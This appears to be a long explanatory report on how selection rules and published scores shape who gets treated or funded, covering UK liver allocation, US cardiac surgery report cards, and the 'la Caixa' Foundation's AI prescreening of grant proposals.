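One strength of the British approach is that its official test of success includes patients who never get a liver. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges its schemes by survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list, and also publishes survival from the day of the operation. A scheme can't improve the first figure simply by choosing healthier recipients, but neither figure includes people who never get on the list.

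Neither figure measures the harm of a long wait. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, a second-hand account of NHS data, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Some of the strongest complaints come from people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. In *NLOS*, the patient charity PSC Support's response to the scheme's review, patients describe their time on the list as "years lost". Centres can allocate some livers themselves, and the charity calls these a lifeline because doctors can give them to patients whom the score disadvantages.

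### The National Appeals Panel

Doctors can ask for an exception when a patient falls outside the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. The National Appeals Panel, set up in 2011, has representatives from all seven transplant centres. Each centre except the one appealing has one vote, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. In an emergency, the other centres must respond within 12 hours.

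A review of the panel's first ten years found 149 appeals. The panel approved 128 and declined 19, and centres withdrew the other two. Of the 118 adults approved, 95 received a transplant. Nearly half of those 95 were emergencies, and a fifth were on ventilators. Even so, 90% were alive five years later, compared with about 83% nationally after first, non-emergency transplants. With only 95 patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%, so they may have done no better than standard patients. But they clearly did well, although the ordinary rules would have kept them off the list.

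This doesn't mean that most excluded patients would do as well. The seven centres together made only about 15 appeals a year, presumably for patients they thought had a strong case. The panel turned down the appeals it found least convincing, and some approved patients became too ill before a liver arrived. The 95 who received a transplant had a median age of 39, compared with about 55 for adults joining the list. Nobody knows how many patients outside the criteria had doctors who never appealed.

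The panel's guidelines also include the same 50% survival requirement as the standard rules. The typical successful appeal was for someone with an unusual condition and a good forecast, so we can learn little from these results about patients with a forecast of 40%. The 90% figure also excludes approved patients who never had the operation. Of the 118 adults approved, about 86 (73%) are known to have had a transplant and survived five years.

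The 19 declined appeals might have been more informative, but none of those patients received a transplant. Twelve had cancer, including neuroendocrine tumours and bile duct cancer, and others had conditions such as severe alcoholic hepatitis. NHS Blood and Transplant now lets some patients with each of these three diagnoses join the transplant list through what it calls service evaluations, though the declined patients might not have met today's conditions. If centres accept everyone who meets set conditions and record what happens, they will learn more about an excluded group than they could from a few appeals. This is closer to a random check, but it covers only the patients experts already consider most promising.

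Appeals are worth keeping because they take few resources and saved dozens of people in a decade. But they depend on a doctor noticing that the rules have wrongly excluded a patient, and they led to only 95 transplants in that time, about 1% of the national total. A successful appeal gets a patient onto the list, but the panel doesn't change anyone's priority, so it can't help a younger patient who is already listed with a low Transplant Benefit Score.

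### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review that was due to finish by summer 2025. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked the review to have the score's calculation peer reviewed, reconsider the weight it gives to age, and take quality of life into account. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced that the review team would present draft recommendations to patients and charities on 23 September.

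The draft proposed allocating livers less by benefit and more by need. According to PSC Support, its needs-based score would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and the draft advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal against their priority, and a public tool would let people calculate their scores. The charity complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

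The recommendation on age matters as much as the move to allocating livers by need. If need means the score's own prediction of survival without a transplant, older patients will keep most of their advantage, because it comes from that prediction. If need means UKELD, the two Edinburgh groups would have about equal priority. Either way, dropping the prediction of survival after a transplant could send more livers to people who are too ill to live long with them, and allocating by benefit did better than allocating by need in the original simulations.

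Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR* (2025) describes statisticians as still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. The Transplant Benefit Score does not appear to have been replaced. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described it as the current system.

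## Surgeons graded on survival, and the patients they turned away

The UK's official test of its liver scheme includes patients who never get a transplant. The first public scores for American heart surgeons covered only the patients each surgeon had operated on, so surgeons could improve their scores by turning away the patients most likely to die.

This is a case of goal displacement, which published scores can cause. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations. In 1911 Robert Michels, who studied European socialist parties, argued that party officials come to care more about preserving the organisation and their own positions than about the cause it was founded to serve. The American sociologist Robert Merton later wrote of a "displacement of goals" among officials who follow rules so strictly that the rules become ends in themselves.

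Surgeons in this case received public scores for patient survival, and they judged for themselves, without AI, who was likely to survive. Two states began publishing scores while most others did not, so researchers could estimate how much of the change in surgeons' behaviour the scores had caused.

### Bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after this operation, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These rates are known as report cards.

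The early results looked excellent. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which New York's surgical death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The rate fell among the best, middling and worst performers.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether surgeons had started operating on different patients. It used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance and can decline a patient, but hospitals have much less control over who arrives with a heart attack. The study therefore followed about 1.8 million heart-attack patients as well as nearly a million bypass patients. If surgeons were turning away the sickest, bypass patients would become healthier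 while heart-attack patients would not.

Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania did shift toward healthier bypass patients. The researchers used spending on each patient's hospital care in the previous year as a rough measure of illness. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states but barely changed in the rest of the country. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by 8% to 9% both in the two states and elsewhere. Surgeons in the two states also did more bypass operations on heart-attack patients than the trend elsewhere would predict, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones.

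The next table shows the changes that Dranove and colleagues attribute to the report cards, assuming the effects began in 1993. Sicker patients are those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, about 29% of the total.

| Patients | Deaths within a year, per 100 patients | Readmitted with heart failure within a year, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −1.0 | +0.3 |
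| All heart-attack patients | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Healthier heart-attack patients | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sicker heart-attack patients | +0.8 | +2.1 |

Someone who studied only bypass patients would conclude that the report cards had saved lives. Dranove and colleagues found the same result in their own data, but attributed it to healthier patients being chosen for surgery. Heart-attack patients as a group did no better, and the sicker ones did worse.

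The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on heart failure. The increase in deaths among all heart-attack patients is only marginally significant, and the increase among sicker ones is no longer statistically significant if we assume the effects began in New York in 1991. Most bypass patients had not had a heart attack, so the rows cover partly different groups of patients.

The amount of harm is also hard to explain. Sicker patients had bypass surgery about as often as before, but they had about 1.7 fewer angioplasties (in which a doctor opens the blocked artery from inside with a balloon, usually leaving a small tube called a stent) per 100 patients. Even if every lost angioplasty had led to a readmission, this would not account for 2.1 more readmissions per 100. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and unmeasured changes in care contributed. Their comparison with only Connecticut,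 Maryland and New Jersey gives more plausible figures of about three fewer procedures and 1.5 more readmissions per 100 sicker patients.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues describe another survey, in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta. The state published death rates for the bypass but not for the repair.

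### A lower death rate with more deaths

An invented example shows how a surgeon's published figure can improve while more patients die. Fifty patients need bypass surgery. The operation is routine for 48 of them, one of whom will die after it. The other two are high-risk. One of them will survive with surgery, but both will die without it.

| | Surgeon operates on all 50 | Surgeon declines the two high-risk patients |
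|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 2 of 50 | 1 of 48 |
| Published death rate | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Deaths among all 50 patients | 2 | 3 |

The surgeon nearly halves the published death rate by declining two patients, but a patient whom surgery could have saved dies. The rate falls because it leaves out patients who didn't have surgery, as does any success rate based only on attempted cases.

Risk adjustment is the standard protection against this. Statisticians use patients' recorded illnesses to estimate how many will die, then divide the actual number of deaths by that estimate. A ratio of 1 means the surgeon did as well as expected. If the statisticians correctly estimate that each high-risk patient has a 50% chance of dying, they expect two deaths among the 50 patients and one among the 48. The ratio is 1 either way, so the surgeon gains nothing by declining anyone.

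Suppose instead that the model gives each of the two patients only a 20% chance of dying. This can easily happen because a database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. The expected number of deaths falls to 1.4, and the surgeon who operates on everyone gets a ratio of 1.43, apparently 43% worse than expected. Declining the two patients brings the ratio back to 1. A surgeon who has examined the patients can often tell which ones are sicker than the records suggest.

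Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the model were right on average. The first is luck. If two high-risk patients each have an independent 50% chance of dying, there is a one-in-four chance that both die, which would give a ratio of 1.5, and the same chance that both survive, which would give 0.5. But a surgeon may fear a ruined reputation more than they value an unusually good score. The second reason is that differences in skill probably matter most with difficult patients, so a mediocre surgeon who takes only easy cases can look almost as good as an excellent one.

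Hospitals can also improve their ratio by recording more illnesses, which raises the expected number of deaths. Some of this is just more complete record-keeping, which the American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) describes as likely in states that publish results. Exaggerating a patient's illnesses also improves the ratio.

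The death rate after angioplasty is also a poor measure of the doctor's skill. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, a review of 1,163 deaths, cites earlier work showing that deaths after the procedure rarely result directly from a complication. Most of the patients who died were very ill when they arrived.

### Angioplasty for patients in shock

In cardiogenic shock, the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood to keep the organs working. Samsky, Morrow and colleagues (2021) report in *Cardiogenic Shock After Acute Myocardial Infarction* that about 40% of patients who develop it after a heart attack die within 30 days. Immediately restoring blood flow through the blocked artery, by angioplasty or bypass surgery, is the only treatment supported by randomised trials. Treatment improves these patients' chances of survival, but many still die, so a doctor who worries about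 a published death rate has a reason to avoid them.

*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared older heart-attack patients in three states that published angioplasty results (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania) with those in seven nearby states that didn't. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in the others. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%.

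States differ in many ways, so the change in Massachusetts after it began publishing results is more informative than a simple comparison between states. Before publication, doctors there treated 44.2% of patients in shock or cardiac arrest, compared with 36.6% in the non-reporting states. Afterwards, they treated 43.9%, compared with 44.8%. The rate in Massachusetts stayed almost the same while the rate in the non-reporting states rose.

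It is less clear whether this harmed patients. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths from heart attacks between reporting and non-reporting states. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012), the researchers thought doctors might have avoided some procedures for fear of bad scores, but also that some of the procedures not performed might have been futile or unnecessary. The American College of Cardiology notes that bypass surgery increased as angioplasty declined, so some patients may have received a more suitable treatment.

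The overall death rate is a weak test of harm to patients in shock because they are a small minority of heart-attack patients. Suppose angioplasty cuts a shock patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. Treating five fewer of every 100 shock patients would then cause one extra death, which would hardly affect the overall rate.

Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory*, looked more directly at high-risk patients. Compared with such patients in other states, those in states with public reporting had half the odds of getting a device to help the heart pump and 19% higher odds of dying in hospital. This suggests harm, but a comparison between states can't show that published scores caused it.

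### When New York stopped counting patients in shock

In response to concerns that doctors were avoiding some patients, New York excluded patients in cardiogenic shock from its published angioplasty figures, on a trial basis in 2006 and permanently from 2008. If fear of a bad score had been holding doctors back, the change should have led them to treat more of these patients.

Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) summarises a study by James McCabe and colleagues of 45,977 patients who went into shock after a heart attack. After New York changed its reporting standards, patients there were 28% more likely to have an angioplasty than before, compared with 9% in four other states. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the other states.

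Bangalore, Guo and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion the same year in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (2016). They matched patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, which did not publish angioplasty results.

| Patients in shock who had an angioplasty | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005, New York counts them | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
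| 2008–2011, permanent exclusion | 40.7% | 57.8% |

Treatment increased more in Michigan, where the rules had not changed. On these figures alone, New York's increase could have been part of a national trend. McCabe's study was larger, but Bangalore and colleagues got largely similar results when they compared New York with New Jersey or California, which were both in McCabe's comparison too. In both studies, New York doctors treated more patients after the exclusion but still treated fewer than doctors elsewhere. The studies differ on whether the exclusion narrowed the gap.

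A change in how hospitals classified patients could also explain the fall in deaths. Once shock patients no longer counted, hospitals had a reason to describe borderline patients as being in shock. Adding these healthier patients to the group would raise its treatment rate and lower its death rate even if doctors treated everyone as before. Neither study's published summary addresses this possibility.

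A later exclusion made no detectable difference to treatment. In 2010 New York stopped counting some patients who had suffered cardiac arrest and were in a coma. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, studied 26,379 heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest. Those in New York were 21% less likely than those in other states to have an angioplasty before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exclusion covered only some of these patients, and doctors may not have been sure in an emergency which patients would be excluded. They may also have avoided the procedure for reasons unrelated to the scores.

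New York has since gone further, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*. The state decided to leave emergency angioplasties out of individual doctors' figures, starting with the report for 2018 to 2021, but keep them in hospitals'. It acted after complaints that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and exaggerating illnesses. The change covers patients whose shock was not "refractory" (resistant to treatment), which implies that some shock patients still counted under the earlier rules.

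Adi, Ramsis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, examined patients at 11 New York hospitals between 2016 and 2022 who were in shock after a type of heart attack usually caused by a completely blocked artery. Doctors used invasive care, such as angioplasty or bypass surgery, for 87% of them. Of the patients who got it, 27% died in hospital, compared with 81% of the others.

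That gap greatly overstates what treatment would have done for the others, who were older and more often had cardiac arrest or severe shock. The most common reasons doctors recorded for withholding it were uncertainty about brain damage (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other serious conditions (25%). Adi and colleagues suspect that fear of risk still influences these decisions. Medical notes are unlikely to show whether it does, since few doctors would record that they were protecting a score. But some of the decisions were clearly reasonable, especially when the patient had refused treatment.

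### Counting everyone with the illness

Excluding a high-risk group from published results removes the reason to avoid those patients, but it also makes it harder to find hospitals that treat them badly. Publishing results for hospitals instead of individual doctors is a compromise, because two unlucky deaths raise the death rate less among a hospital's thousand patients than among one doctor's fifty.

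Another option is to count everyone with the illness, whether or not they had the procedure. In the bypass example, the published death rate would then rise from 4% to 6% when the surgeon declined the two high-risk patients, instead of falling to 2.1%. Dranove and colleagues recommend studying such report cards. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness in the early 1990s, and the researchers found no robust evidence that doctors there had changed which patients they treated. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without procedure-based report cards. But the California and Wisconsin report cards used cruder data, and doctors may have taken less notice of them.

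Counting deaths among everyone with an illness doesn't guarantee better care either. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care for patients* compared 135 Japanese hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 similar hospitals that didn't. Joining had no significant effect on the unadjusted death rate among heart-attack patients. A figure for everyone with an illness is also less useful to a patient choosing a surgeon.

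The case for publishing results remains reasonable. Dranove and colleagues found that sicker heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which suggests that the scores helped match difficult cases with more capable hospitals. Their data covered at most the first four years of reporting, too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to benefit from investment in better care. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, report that reviews find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, although results vary widely between studies. For example, one study covered in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that deaths in Cleveland fell no faster under a reporting programme than in the rest of the state.

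Studies that include only treated patients can't settle the disagreement, because better surgery and stricter selection both lower the death rate after an operation. States still publish results by procedure. PHC4's *Cardiac Procedures Report* (2025), which contains Pennsylvania's latest figures, has a separate section on angioplasty for patients who had not had a heart attack. Separating planned procedures from emergencies makes the comparison between hospitals fairer, but it still leaves out patients whom doctors declined to treat.

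## The "la Caixa" Foundation: removing grant proposals before peer review

In 2022 the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, one of the largest charities in southern Europe, was preparing to let AI remove weak grant proposals before experts reviewed them. It first ran the system alongside its normal selection process without acting on the results, so it could see how the proposals marked for removal would have fared. This gave it better evidence about the cases it meant to drop than the death rates published by New York and Pennsylvania, which left out every patient a surgeon declined and forced researchers to look for those patients in other records.

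The foundation's main health programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €500,000 for one institution and €1 million for a consortium. Around one proposal in twenty wins. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and the best-scoring proposals go on to interviews, where committees choose the winners. A winnable case here is a proposal that would win a grant if it went through the full process, whether or not the research would turn out well.

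### Three models and two checkers

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), who work for either the foundation or its technology suppliers, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. The system uses three language models that specialise in biomedical text and are far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Developers trained them on the full text of past proposals and reviewers' scores, leaving out applicants' personal details. Each model sorts new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19.

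The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then take a quick look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to peer review. Otherwise, the foundation removes it. This is more cautious than the procedure in Kent, where a supervisor sees a low-scoring assault case only if certain answers trigger a review.

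The models classify a proposal by its statistical similarity to earlier ones, not by any criteria for good science. The foundation can show which sections lowered a proposal's score but can't fully explain why. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered this the system's main technical limitation. They were also concerned that applicants had no way to appeal, unlike British doctors whose patients fall outside the rules for a liver transplant.

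### The hidden trial of 2022

In the trial year, 546 proposals went through peer review as usual. The models flagged 116 of them and the checkers rescued 30, so the system would have removed 86. After the committees had chosen the winners, the foundation compared their decisions with the system's. None of the 30 rescued proposals had reached the interviews, but one of the 86 had won a grant.

The false omission rate was therefore 1 in 86, or 1.2%. If about 30 proposals won that year, as the programme's usual success rate suggests, the miss rate was about 3%. Removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated 12 or 13 of the roughly 80 that reached the interviews, including about five winners. The system seems to have removed only one of those 80, the proposal that won. So the models and checkers together could recognise proposals with little chance of winning.

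With only one lost winner, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. If the interviewers had been slightly less impressed by that project, the same system would have appeared to miss no winners.

In the trial, at least one proposal that the system marked for removal won a grant. This rules out the strongest claim for the system, that the proposals it removes "have no chance of being finally selected". Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation made that claim to Nature, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, Briefly's digest of the story.

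### Live use since 2023

The foundation began removing proposals in 2023. In 2025, Briefly reports, the models flagged 122 of 714 proposals and the checkers cleared 46 of them. The foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) confirms that the tool was still in use this year, when the checkers agreed to remove 78 flagged proposals and one more applicant withdrew after a flag.

| Edition | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued | Removed | Winners among the removed |
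|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 1 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | unknown |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | unknown |
| 2026 | 800 | at least 79 | not published | 78 | unknown |

During the trial, every flagged proposal also got a full review, so the foundation could tell if a winner had been flagged. Nobody has reviewed the removed proposals since 2023, so the foundation's records can't show how many winners it now loses. It loses about one a year if the false omission rate is still 1.2%, and four or five if the rate is 6%, which the trial can't rule out.

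The number of grants would be the same too, because the money for a removed proposal that would have won goes to the next one on the list. This makes the mistake less harmful than not treating a premature infant who could have lived. The loss to science is the difference in value between the removed project and its replacement, which may be small, though the applicant loses a great deal.

Some results from live use are reassuring. In 2023, only one of the 35 rescued proposals reached the interviews, and it didn't win. Proposals that one or two of the models had put in the bottom class went straight to peer review. Only one of those reached the interviews, and it didn't win either. If proposals just above the threshold almost never succeed, typical proposals below it should do even worse. But these results can't show what happens to a proposal like the 2022 winner, which all three models and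 both checkers rejected.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars people who led a proposal removed at this stage in 2026 from leading one in 2027. This rule also blocks another source of evidence, because the foundation might notice its mistake if researchers could resubmit a removed proposal the next year and win. Researchers whose proposals scored below 5.50 in peer review face the same ban, but at least three experts had assessed those proposals. The 2027 call closed on 18 November and includes the same kind of content check, although its public description doesn't specify whether AI still does the flagging.

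Many of the checkers questioned whether the system saved enough work to be worthwhile. In 2025 it spared experts at least 228 full reviews (76 proposals with three reviewers each), but it required 244 quick checks (122 proposals with two checkers each). It therefore saves a lot of work only if a quick check takes much less work than a full review. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect that it does, and their main aim is to protect the outside reviewers, who are hard to recruit and had complained about immature proposals.

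### Unusual proposals and the people who could rescue them

The winner that the system would have removed was unlike the projects the programme usually funds. Its reviewers disagreed about it, and some thought its impact would be too local. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the models may flag a proposal because it is highly original or because its language differs from that of past winners. They rely on the checkers to recognise the value of such a proposal.

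The checkers didn't manage this in the trial. None of the 30 proposals they rescued got past peer review, and they agreed to remove the one flagged proposal that won a grant. They also looked at 13 proposals the models hadn't flagged, and would have rejected one that went on to win, which was also an unusual project. Over 2022 and 2023 the checkers rescued 65 proposals, none of which won, whereas 65 average proposals would have included three or four winners.

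At a workshop after the trial, the checkers worried that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal made it hard to judge neutrally. Agreeing with the model also spares them from justifying why they overruled it. They discussed not being told which proposals the model had flagged, but the foundation replied that they would then have to read every proposal as carefully as in a full review. The foundation prefers to remind them that sending a weak proposal to peer review is a much less serious mistake than removing a good one.

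The checkers rescued 26% of flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, so they aren't simply accepting the models' flags. To find out how much the flags influence them, the foundation could mix in many more unflagged proposals and tell only some checkers which proposals the models had flagged.

Even a few unusual proposals may be a serious loss, because a funder looking for discoveries may value one surprising project more than several predictable ones. But the models predict only how reviewers will score a proposal. The trial counted an original proposal as lost only if the committee funded it. If the reviewers and committee were also too conservative to fund it, the trial treated its removal as correct. If other funders adopt the system, as the foundation suggests they might, they could all reject the same unusual proposal for the same reason.

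### Training on proposals nobody scored

The foundation plans to retrain the models every year. Using them to remove proposals makes retraining harder, because removed proposals never get a score, which leaves fewer low-scoring examples to train on. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to treat the removed proposals as more examples of the bottom class, "despite having no score".

Suppose ten proposals a year use an unfamiliar method, and reviewers would score eight of them low and two high. A model trained on full reviews can learn that a fifth of such proposals are good. If the system removes all ten and the developers label them as bad, the next model learns from that year's records that none are. It becomes more likely to flag similar proposals the following year, and each removal adds another example labelled bad. Testing the model on these records wouldn't reveal the problem, because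 the removed proposals are labelled as if reviewers had scored them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trusted child-maltreatment call workers in a similar way, but only where the workers' past decisions had been consistent. The foundation's checkers know that the models have flagged a proposal, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the proposal is bad.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want human experts to curate the training data, which might catch some errors. Leaving the removed proposals out of that data wouldn't solve the problem, since the models would have less and less recent information about weak proposals. A small random check like Kent's would help more. Sending eight of this year's 78 removed proposals to peer review would have taken about 24 reviews. At the trial's rate, it might take ten years of these checks to find one winner, but every proposal checked would get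 a score, and several scores well above 5.54 would show that the bottom-class label was unreliable.

Retraining could also entrench any bias in reviewers' past scores, because models trained on those scores can learn it. Before the trial, the foundation checked earlier selections for gender and geographic bias and found no evidence of systematic bias. Its 2026 results and the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) allow a rough check of the screening. Over the two years, the foundation removed 11.5% of proposals led by women and 9.0% of those led by men. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap in final success rates was wider, at 2.8% for women and 5.6% for men, and most of it arose after the screening. These figures don't show what caused either gap.

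### Peer review as a yardstick

Reviewers often disagree about grant proposals, which limits how well any model can predict their scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report that correlations between reviewers at major funders are often between 0.2 and 0.4.

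Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the results more consistent. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average scores from two separate groups of three should correlate at (3 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.3), or 0.56. At that level, a different group of three would still produce a noticeably different list of winners.

This noise does limited damage to triage because the system removes the lowest-ranked proposals, while winners come from the top. If scores follow a bell curve and the two groups' scores correlate at 0.56, a proposal that one group puts in the lowest sixth has about one chance in 400 of reaching the other group's top 6%. The risk is higher in practice because the models can only estimate how reviewers would judge a proposal.

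Luck may play a larger part among the finalists. In the 2020 edition, their positions on lists of 12 moved by an average of 3.79 places between the remote reviews and the interviews. Shuffling 12 names at random would move each by an average of 3.97 places, so the first ranking was almost useless for predicting the second. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues present the movement as evidence that the interviews are important. Interviews may reveal strengths that a written proposal doesn't, or both rankings may be mostly noise. The foundation could find out which by having two committees separately interview the same finalists.

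General-purpose language models have produced weaker results as grant reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall gave 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 to six mid-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers. The models' scores correlated at 0.22 on average with the experts' scores. Scores from pairs of expert panels correlated at 0.62, though only 26 applications had scores from two panels. The models did about as well with just the title and summary as with the full text, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models' scores are guesses based on patterns. They still think the results broadly support the foundation's approach, in which people make the final decision.

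Chandan G. (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested automated screening on 959 proposals from a national programme. The system based on a language model excluded more than half of the proposals that the selection committee chose. Random removal would miss that many only if it excluded more than half of all proposals, while the "la Caixa" system removes about a tenth. The foundation's models also benefit from training on its own programme's proposals and scores. A funder using a general-purpose model could not assume a miss rate near 3%.

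### More applications, many written with AI

Funders are interested in these tools because they are receiving many more applications. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a study by RoRI, an institute that studies how science is funded, reports figures from 12 partner funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, who did the study, think AI writing tools caused much of this growth, but they can't yet prove it.

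UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder, has a similar problem. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved. Together these changes would cut the success rate by almost three-quarters. UKRI is releasing data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether AI could reduce reviewers' workload.

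The "la Caixa" Foundation received 493 proposals in 2023 and 800 in 2026. After screening, 430 went to peer review in 2023 and 721 in 2026, so the peer-review workload grew by two-thirds despite the AI system. The share of proposals the system removed fell from 13% to 10%.

Screening out weak proposals will help even less if few proposals are weak. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that only 5% of applications in the RoRI study fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Rees and Wilsdon predict that reviewers will have to make "largely arbitrary choices" among good proposals. They suggest giving less weight to the written proposal and using AI to compare applicants' research records, though they acknowledge that this could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

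AI writing tools may also make proposals more alike. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied confidential proposals from two US universities and all public awards from the two main US research funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated AI use from word patterns in the abstracts, then measured how closely each project resembled work the agency had funded the year before.

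Qian and colleagues found that when the same researcher used more AI, the proposal tended to be closer to recently funded work. Going from low to high AI use lowered an award's distinctiveness ranking by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Smoother wording alone doesn't seem to explain this, because having AI rewrite abstracts from 2021 barely changed their measured distinctiveness. At the NIH, high AI use was associated with a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more publications, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At the NSF, they found no link between AI use and either funding or publications.

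These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more often when their project is already conventional. But if AI does make proposals more like past winners, a screen that compares proposals with past ones will flag fewer AI-assisted proposals, whatever their scientific merit. Researchers who write about an unfamiliar idea in their own words will then stand out more.

The foundation may add to this pressure itself. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) listed plans for a proposal-writing assistant and public access to the screening algorithm in a conference abstract, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*. Access would let applicants find weaknesses before they submit, which is fairer than removing their work with little explanation. It would also let them revise a draft until the models stopped flagging it, without necessarily improving the research.

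### Drawing lots

Some of the foundation's checkers suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening, arguing that it would be cheaper and fairer. The foundation considered this and refused. About 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that stage could fund poor projects. The foundation regards the interviews as essential because some top-scoring finalists fail there and lower-scoring ones win, so it also ruled out a lottery after peer review.

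The first reason is persuasive, because if the foundation had drawn its 34 winners in 2025 at random from the 638 proposals that passed the screening, about ten grants would have gone to immature projects. The second is weaker, because the large changes in rank between the reviews and the interviews could be noise. If two committees often disagreed about the same finalists, drawing lots among those with similar scores would be about as accurate as interviewing them, and cheaper.

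Several funders already use lotteries in this limited way. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas, after a panel excludes unsuitable proposals. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed the applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants, but 40% supported it for other grants. Most said they had spent as much time on their applications as they would have without a lottery. The British Academy began drawing lots among good applications for small grants in 2022, and has reported a more diverse group of winners.

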